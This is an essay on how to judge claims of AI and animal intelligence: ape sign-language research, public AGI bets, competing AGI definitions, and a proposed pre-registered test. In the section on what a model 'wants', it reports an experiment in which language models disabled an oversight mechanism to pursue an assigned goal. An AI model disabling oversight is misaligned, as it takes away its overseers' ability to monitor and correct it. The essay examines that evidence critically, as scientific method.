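Trained scientists made a similar mistake about apes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes how Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a young chimpanzee called Washoe almost as a child and taught her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs within a few years. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which many people took to be a phrase she had invented. Francine Patterson reported that a gorilla called Koko had learned more than 1,000 signs, and claimed in 1978 that language was no longer exclusively human.

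The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show the same with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. When he later studied videos of Nim's sessions closely, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, often by cueing the sign they expected. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and consisted of repetitions such as "give orange me give eat orange". This fitted well with a more mundane explanation, that Nim had learned he would eventually get food if he kept making signs connected with it. Terrace also pointed out that Washoe might have been naming two things she could see, some water and a bird.

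Terrace's discovery resembled the exposure of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. This was an altered test in the sense used earlier, because it removed the questioner's cue without making the arithmetic harder.

Summerfield and colleagues blame the ape researchers' mistake on excitement, personal attachment to the animals, reliance on anecdotes and the lack of a clear theory. The researchers had not said what would count as language or what they would expect to see if the apes had not learned it, so they judged success by their own impressions.

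The story does not show that scepticism about animals is always safer. In a 1993 study by Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues, a bonobo called Kanzi responded correctly to 72% of about 660 spoken requests, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. The speaker was out of sight for most of the requests. Terrace's conclusion about Nim concerned producing sentences, so it could be right without settling what apes can understand.

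Gilestro describes the opposite error. The primatologist Frans de Waal called it "anthropodenial", the refusal to credit animals with humanlike abilities whatever they do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner added "anthropofabulation", judging animals by an inflated idea of how well people think. Gilestro's example is the New Caledonian crow, which makes hooked tools and uses one tool to fetch another. He says sceptics attributed each new finding to instinct, then conditioning, then a narrow adaptation, and took decades to concede that crows reason about causes. Instinct and conditioning were fair hypotheses while they led to new experiments, and those experiments are part of why the case for crows is now strong.

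### Describing what a model "wants"

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, apply the ape research to claims that language models "scheme", or covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it that "nothing else matters". The model then found information that its developers wanted something else, and that it could achieve its goal by disabling an oversight mechanism. Models sometimes disabled the mechanism. The researchers wrote that the transcripts made it very clear that "models understand that they are scheming".

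Here too there is a more mundane explanation, that the model was following an emphatic instruction. Researchers can test this by removing the instruction, or by telling the model to preserve oversight, and measuring how often it still disables the mechanism. Summerfield and colleagues recommend such controls, along with clearer theories, fewer anecdotes and no mentalistic language that the evidence doesn't support. They say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously, and they also credit AI with being the first non-human agent to master natural language.

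Human influence is easier to trace in models than in apes. Terrace needed hours of video to discover what the trainers had done, whereas anyone with the full prompt and transcript can see exactly what a model was told and how it answered. Whether a model "wanted" to disable oversight matters less to safety than to psychology, because oversight is disabled either way. But whether it was scheming or following instructions affects what people should expect when nobody gives the instruction. If models disabled oversight without such an instruction, sceptics could no longer explain the behaviour as following instructions.

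### Why bias does not settle the question

A bias can explain why someone holds a view, but it doesn't show that the view is false. An enthusiast who uses these findings to say that critics deny machine understanding because they feel threatened may be right about the motive, as may a critic who says that enthusiasts have fallen for the ELIZA effect, but neither has shown that the other side is wrong. Searle's argument about the room, for example, is equally good or bad whether or not he disliked the idea of thinking machines.

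These experiments also measure averages. When two groups differ by a fraction of a point on a seven-point scale, most individuals could have given the same rating after reading either text, so nobody can use the result to explain a particular critic's judgment.

Bias matters more when we have to take somebody's word. If a person would deny that a machine understands no matter what it did, their denial is not evidence about the machine, and neither is the praise of a person who would be impressed by anything. But an uninformative opinion is not evidence for the opposite one either, so if we discovered that every critic was biased, we would be left with the evidence we had before they spoke.

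Terrace had as strong a motive as anyone to believe that Nim could use language, since he once hoped to take him to Africa as an interpreter. He changed his mind because the videos showed what the trainers were doing with their hands, which he could not have learned by examining his own motives.

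## How to state a criterion in advance

Terrace could check his impressions of Nim against hours of video, but people who judge machines rarely keep any record of what they used to think. Nicholas Carlini (2024) warns in *You should forecast the future of AI* that it can be hard to remember what seemed impossible only a few years ago. Writing a forecast down solves that problem. If two people who disagree make a bet, they also have to settle what would count as a result before either of them knows it.

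### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee who expected rapid progress. Their article, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

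Many adults could manage something like the first four tasks: following the plot of a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Two more require an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without citing imaginary cases, and writing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines. The last four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

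A system that did everything an ordinary adult or an expert can do on this list would score six, so Brundage needs at least two of the last four. Probably no human being could do eight of the tasks. Marcus and Brundage rightly agree that a score of eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. But a score of six or seven would be poor evidence against it, and they don't say what they would conclude from such a score.

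The bet is worth taking for Brundage only if his probability of winning, p, makes $2,000p greater than $20,000(1 − p), which means p must be above 20/22, or about 91%. Marcus needs only a 9% chance of winning, so his side of the bet reveals very little about his beliefs, as noted in an update to the terms. Forecasters on Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance in January 2025, when 54 people had answered the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. At that probability, he would lose $16,260 on average.

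However, both men also pledged to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so the bet decides only where the money goes. If Brundage wins, he will still give away $20,000, but to a charity of his choice. Suppose he thinks a dollar does 90% as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own. Losing then costs him the equivalent of $2,000, and winning gains him the equivalent of $200. The break-even probability is still 91%, but he loses only a tenth as much if he is wrong, so someone less confident might take the bet for the publicity. The pledge therefore makes the bet a weaker measure of what Brundage believes.

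A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the result, with broad discretion. They must consider whether each task was feasible with modest resources, roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody had tried it. This prevents Marcus from winning just because no company wanted to write a great screenplay, but the judges may have to guess what an untested system would have done. They can easily detect an imaginary legal case, but deciding what counts as "Pulitzer-caliber" is largely a matter of taste.

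Marcus and Brundage have made the mathematics task easier since first proposing it, when it covered arbitrary proofs from the literature. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they limited it to proofs that use only theorems and definitions already in computer-checkable libraries, or that a reader could connect to those libraries with at most N pages of extra reading. A system must also convert 20 out of 20 papers, and one that converts 95% of such papers correctly would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. Changing the task openly, before a result, was reasonable, but they have not yet chosen N and should do so before a system gets close to passing.

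Marcus (2025) predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. *2025 in AI predictions*, an outside review, judged that he was correct and that AI could perhaps pass the reading task. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten, in remarks reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. Marcus is a party to the bet, so this is his opinion rather than a ruling by the judges. Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score is relevant to the video game task, but it doesn't show that Astra can learn "almost any" new game.

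### Five pictures

Scott Alexander's bet about image generators had much narrower terms, and people still argued about who had won. In June 2022 OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, which was bad at "compositionality", or combining things as a description specifies. Given a prompt about an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected slightly better models to solve most such problems. A commenter called Vitor thought the failures came from the lack of "an actual internal world model", and offered to bet.

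*Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the terms of the bet. The two men fixed five prompts, including "Pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball". On 1 June 2025 they would give each prompt ten tries on the best model available. Alexander would win $100 if three of the five prompts each produced at least one picture that was correct "in every particular". Gwern Branwen would judge any disagreement.

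Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had passed three prompts. Imagen would not generate images of people, so he had substituted robots. He also made allowances for a robot that did not look much like a farmer, arguing that the substitution had made the prompt harder.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, had ten of its workers check the pictures. They clearly passed only the one of a cat in a top hat, and split evenly over whether a globe on a llama's rear counted as a bell on its tail. The company also showed workers the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. This was a good check because people who know what a picture is supposed to show are more likely to see it. Nobody mentioned a farmer or a cathedral for the picture that was supposed to show both. Alexander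 withdrew his claim and waited.

Judges disagreed again about a later model, Imagen 3. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a reader's post, gave it four out of five, while Alexander gave a set of its pictures from December 2024 three out of five.

| When | Model | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander), 1 (Surge AI) |
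| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Surge AI) |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | 4 (a reader), 3 (Alexander) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 (Alexander) |

Gwern agreed that Alexander had won in 2025, but he still had to decide that a basketball was red after allowing for the picture's yellow tint.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He pointed out that the prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. GPT-4o did well on one new prompt, a scientist in a nightclub with a blue frisbee and a red basketball. It failed all four times on a harder prompt for five figures in a row, including a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels.

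Marcus had written in 2022, in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, that compositionality had always been his touchstone for AI, so he did not invent this standard to avoid defeat. Edwin Chen of Surge AI had also questioned the test before anyone passed it. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, he expected a model to win by 2025 but asked how well the bet measured understanding of images.

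The rule for winning supports their doubts. A model that gets a picture right only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten tries, and about a 99% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. A model with a 7% success rate would have about an even chance of winning. The bet therefore tested whether a model could sometimes draw such scenes, while "mastery" suggests that it usually can. Alexander reports that GPT-4o did better than the rule required and got the pictures right on the first try, but this result covers only those five prompts.

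Alexander was more careful in 2022, when he said he didn't want to claim that Imagen had fully mastered compositionality. By 2025 he was saying the bet was about whether AI would "master" it. Vitor had called the problem "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI, and had proposed a bet to test that view. He could still maintain that image models lack a world model, since pictures alone cannot settle that, but the result should make him less confident about what such models cannot draw. The two men would have avoided much of this argument if they had written down what each would conclude from a win or a loss.

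### Two hours with each candidate

In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. They tried to remove more of the ambiguity with detailed rules, published that year as *A Wager on the Turing Test*. The rules call for three judges, three human participants and one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, for a total of 24 hours.

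To pass, the computer must meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must say it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three human candidates. The human candidates face the same judges under the same conditions, so their results serve as a baseline.

The rules also define a human as someone whose intelligence has no mechanical or genetic enhancement beyond what existed in 2001. Without this limit, a participant with an AI assistant could make the comparison meaningless. The computer may simulate neurons but not contain biological ones, which restricts what the machine is made of but not how it processes a conversation.

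Even so, the rules don't say how many trials the computer must pass in a session, which needs at least three. If it has a 30% chance in each trial and one pass is enough, it has a 66% chance of winning in three trials. Kurzweil and Kapor can also change rules that turn out to be unfair or contrary to Turing's intent, but only if both agree. Allowing such changes is sensible for a bet lasting decades.

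Kurzweil turned down an early opportunity to claim success in 2014, when some judges took a chatbot for a 13-year-old boy. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reported that he found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. He was applying his standard against his own interest, since he had $20,000 at stake. The five-minute test that GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 does not meet the rules either. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) still gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass his version.

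### Definitions that somebody could score

Forecasts about AGI are much harder to judge when nobody defines the term. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score the prediction "AGI 2027" in that year's *State of AI Report*. Its publisher, the investor Nathan Benaich, grades his own forecasts every year and requires a forecast with several conditions to meet all of them, but the AGI forecast has no conditions to check.

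Lee contrasts Benaich's date with a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which defines AGI as outperforming top-10% experts at non-physical work for no more than five times what a person costs. The survey's median answer was 2050. Both dates could be right if Benaich means something easier, but without a definition readers can't tell.

According to Diario TI, *Levels of AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, classifies systems by how broad their abilities are and how well they perform, and examines how these relate to a system's autonomy. This is an improvement on a single yes or no because it distinguishes a system that does a few things brilliantly from one that does many things adequately. But people still have to choose which tasks represent a broad range, and state how reliable a system must be and how much human help it may have at each level.

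Diario TI shows how much judgments of Astra depended on the choice of criteria. The consultancy Forrester called it an early form of "competent AGI", citing its learning, collaboration and tool building. Its analysts admitted that the learning they observed lasted only for a session and that collaboration was still unreliable. The AGI Society considered the published evidence insufficient. It also distinguished abilities Astra had failed to show from abilities nobody had tested. A definition needs this distinction so that an untested ability does not count as a failure.

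Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published another definition of AGI in 2025. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite it in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* as confirming that AGI requires robustness, dependable generalisation beyond selected benchmarks, and resistance to systematic failure. All three are conditions on behaviour, and good ones, but anyone who uses them to deny that a current system is AGI has to say how rare the failures must be and whether most people would meet the same standard.

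### The claim that AGI has already arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, answer yes (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that the conclusion is straightforward once people make fair comparisons and avoid a bias towards human beings.

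*Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) defines general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance in them. Typical cases, including people, show how much is sufficient. The paper also makes Gilestro's complaint about critics, describing hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" as a dogmatic commitment to scepticism.

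The comparison with people is the strongest part of their case, because a standard that no human could meet would be absurd. Their definition is weaker because they published it after the systems they credit already existed, and "sufficient" is vague enough to fit the result. They could reply that they took the general approach from Turing. It would still help to know which earlier models fall short, and what discovery about current ones would make them withdraw the claim. Otherwise, both enthusiasts and critics can change what counts as "sufficient" to suit their own views.

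In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that engineers design language models to produce the signs of thought, so using those signs as evidence is circular. He says that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but that concluding it does know the law is a further inference. Until he says what else knowing the law requires, this is a conceptual thesis. He then adds that current systems do not even behave as if they know the law, particularly in valuing truth. This second claim is much more useful because lawyers could test it, for example by checking how often a model cites a case that does not support its argument.

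Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse the *Nature* comment of redefining AGI and of giving too little attention to mechanism. They argue, correctly, that similar behaviour can come from different processes. They also say that similar behaviour alone provides no insight into whether a system can, for example, correct errors and generalise reliably, but these abilities are patterns of behaviour that altered tests can reveal. The older definition they defend, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is also about behaviour, since it describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

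They have better evidence in the study by Loru and colleagues of how people and models judge news sources. When evidence was sparse or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while models tended to give confident answers. This difference could matter in practice, and a criterion could include it. Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in ten years, but a technology's effect on productivity also depends on prices, laws and how quickly firms reorganise. Two of their sources on the work tasks AI can perform date from 2023, so they don't describe the systems that the *Nature* comment was about.

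| Criterion | Behaviour | Mechanism | Room for reinterpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | None, but limits on cost, tailoring and human help | "Pulitzer-caliber", tasks nobody has tried |
| Alexander and Vitor | Three of five pictures | None | What counts as correct, what a win proves |
| Kurzweil and Kapor | Seeming human in two-hour interviews | None, but no biological neurons | Number of trials, "unfair" rules |
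| *Levels of AGI* | Breadth and performance | None | Which tasks represent breadth |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Robustness, generalisation, no systematic failures | None | How rare failures must be |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to people's | None | "Sufficient" |

None of these criteria includes a condition on a system's internal process. Critics who think that process is decisive have therefore either left it out of the bets they accepted or not yet turned it into a condition that anyone could check.

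### What to write down

The disputes over these bets and definitions suggest what a usable criterion has to fix before the test.

1. State the claim in one sentence, and say whether it concerns behaviour, mechanism or the meaning of a word.
2. Use tasks that the system cannot have seen in training. The parties can agree in advance on how someone will make the tasks without making them yet.
3. Give the same tasks to people under the same limits, and say which people. A typical adult and a Nobel laureate are both human baselines.
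4. Fix the harness, the settings and the budget. With the standard harness, ARC Prize recorded scores for Astra that ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it was set to do.
5. Include altered versions that should defeat the shortcut the critic suspects, and let people try those too.
6. If mechanism matters, name the process and the causal intervention that would show whether the system uses it.
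7. Choose judges whom both sides accept, and limit what they may decide.
8. Set a date, and say what happens if nobody has run the test by then.
9. Have each side write down what it will conclude from a pass and from a failure.

People most often leave out the last item, though it does the most to prevent a later change of subject. It also lets both sides skip a pointless test, one where a critic would conclude nothing from a pass and an enthusiast would conclude nothing from a failure.

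### An illustration: learning an unfamiliar game

The following criterion is invented, and the numbers are only examples. It concerns a model whose developer has already stopped training it.

| Element | Illustrative terms |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar computer game by playing it, at least as well as a typical adult. |
| Tasks | Independent designers make 40 new games after training ends and keep them offline. |
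| Human baseline | 200 adults play eight games each, so 40 people play each game. The limit for a game is the number of moves within which half of its players finish. Designers replace any game that fewer than 60% of pilot testers can finish. |
| Harness and budget | The system uses settings available to every customer, including memory, with no software written for the games. It gets one attempt and up to $100 per game. |
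| Altered versions | Each game has a second version in which one rule changes halfway through. Another 200 adults set the limits for these. |
| Pass mark | The system must finish at least 26 of the 40 original games and 26 of the 40 altered ones within the limits. It fails if it finishes 14 or fewer in either set. After any other result, the judges repeat the test with new games. |
| Mechanism | A separate claim says that the system uses its written notes about the rules to choose moves. Experimenters falsify a rule in the notes at 50 points where the true and false rules call for different moves. The next move must fit the false rule at least 35 times, compared with at most 10 times after a change to an irrelevant note. |
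| Judges | Each side names one judge, and those two choose a third. They decide only whether everyone followed the terms. |
| Date | Testing starts on 1 June 2028, and the judges report by 1 September. If no developer enters a system, neither side may claim a result. |
| After a pass | The critic accepts that the system can learn unfamiliar games of this kind. The enthusiast does not call this proof of AGI. |
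| After a failure | The enthusiast accepts that the system has not shown this ability, and does not blame the harness. The critic does not say that no future system could have it. |

Under these limits, people finish 20 of the 40 games in time on average. Someone with a 50% chance of finishing each game in time would finish at least 26 by luck only about 4% of the time. The budget is generous compared with what people were paid, since ARC Prize gave participants about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

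Suppose first that a system finishes 33 of the original games and 30 of the altered ones, but follows the falsified notes only 8 times out of 50. It has passed the behavioural test, so the critic must accept that it can learn unfamiliar games. The enthusiast can no longer cite the notes to explain how it learns them. The critic could usefully investigate what the system relies on instead, but cannot withdraw the concession by objecting to the process, because the claim about the notes is separate under the terms.

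A second system finishes 35 of the original games but only 11 of the altered ones. It fails, and the enthusiast can't object that changing the rules makes any game harder, because the limits were based on how people did on the same altered games. The result fits the critic's suspicion that the system recognises familiar types of game and applies stored strategies. It doesn't prove this, since the system might learn rules well but be slow to give them up. The critic could test this second explanation by changing a rule and telling the system that a change has happened. If the system then does as well as people, the stored-strategy explanation becomes less plausible.

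A third system finishes 12 original games and 9 altered ones. Its developer then writes special software for the games and reports a score of 38. The system still fails, because the developer had agreed to a harness without such software, and the games were no longer new by then. If the developer thinks the general settings held the system back, it can propose different ones and test them on 40 new games, which would turn the excuse into a prediction that could be wrong.

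A supporter of Searle could accept all three verdicts and still say that none of the systems understands what a game is. This is consistent with the criterion, which is not about understanding. But the supporter can't then describe the first system's success as a failure to learn games.

### Training for the test

One objection to publishing a criterion is that developers will then train for it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call this "teaching to the test" and say it produces systems that do well on benchmarks but worse in slightly different conditions. If they are right, a criterion stated in advance may be less trustworthy than one kept secret.

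The objection is strongest when the parties publish the questions themselves, as Alexander and Vitor did. They could instead have published a method for generating them and had the judge draw 20 at random on the day. Suppose each prompt asks for five figures in a row, each combining one of 50 characters with one of 40 unusual features. That gives 2,000 possible figures and 2,000⁵, or 3.2 × 10¹⁶, possible prompts. Developers would know what sort of picture to expect, but they could not prepare for each prompt separately. A model that drew nearly all 20 correctly would have learned something general about combining characters with features.

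The first two tasks in the Marcus and Brundage bet work in a similar way. Developers know that the system will have to follow a film, but they can't train it on a film that does not yet exist. A developer who prepares by making a model better at following films in general has given it the ability in question. Learner drivers also train for a test whose rules they know in advance, and we don't call their driving fake. Salvaggio's charge of circularity is therefore too broad. Using the same kind of task to build and to judge a system is a problem mainly when training on that task lets the system pass without having the ability.

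This can happen even with new questions if the claim is about learning something unfamiliar, as some suspect it did with ARC-AGI-2. The criterion for unfamiliar games has the same weakness, because keeping the 40 games secret does not stop a developer from training a model on millions of similar ones.

After training has ended, the designers could also have the system and people play games presented through sound or written descriptions. If the new format lowers the system's scores much more than people's, practice with the familiar format probably explains part of its original score. If it doesn't, a critic who still blames practice should say what kind of game would reveal its effect.

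The judges should also publish the games afterwards and never reuse them for this kind of test. The next system would then face new games, with the same claim, human baseline and pass mark. Raising the pass mark because the last system reached it would move the goalposts, but replacing used games doesn't, just as a school can keep the same standard when it writes a new exam each year.
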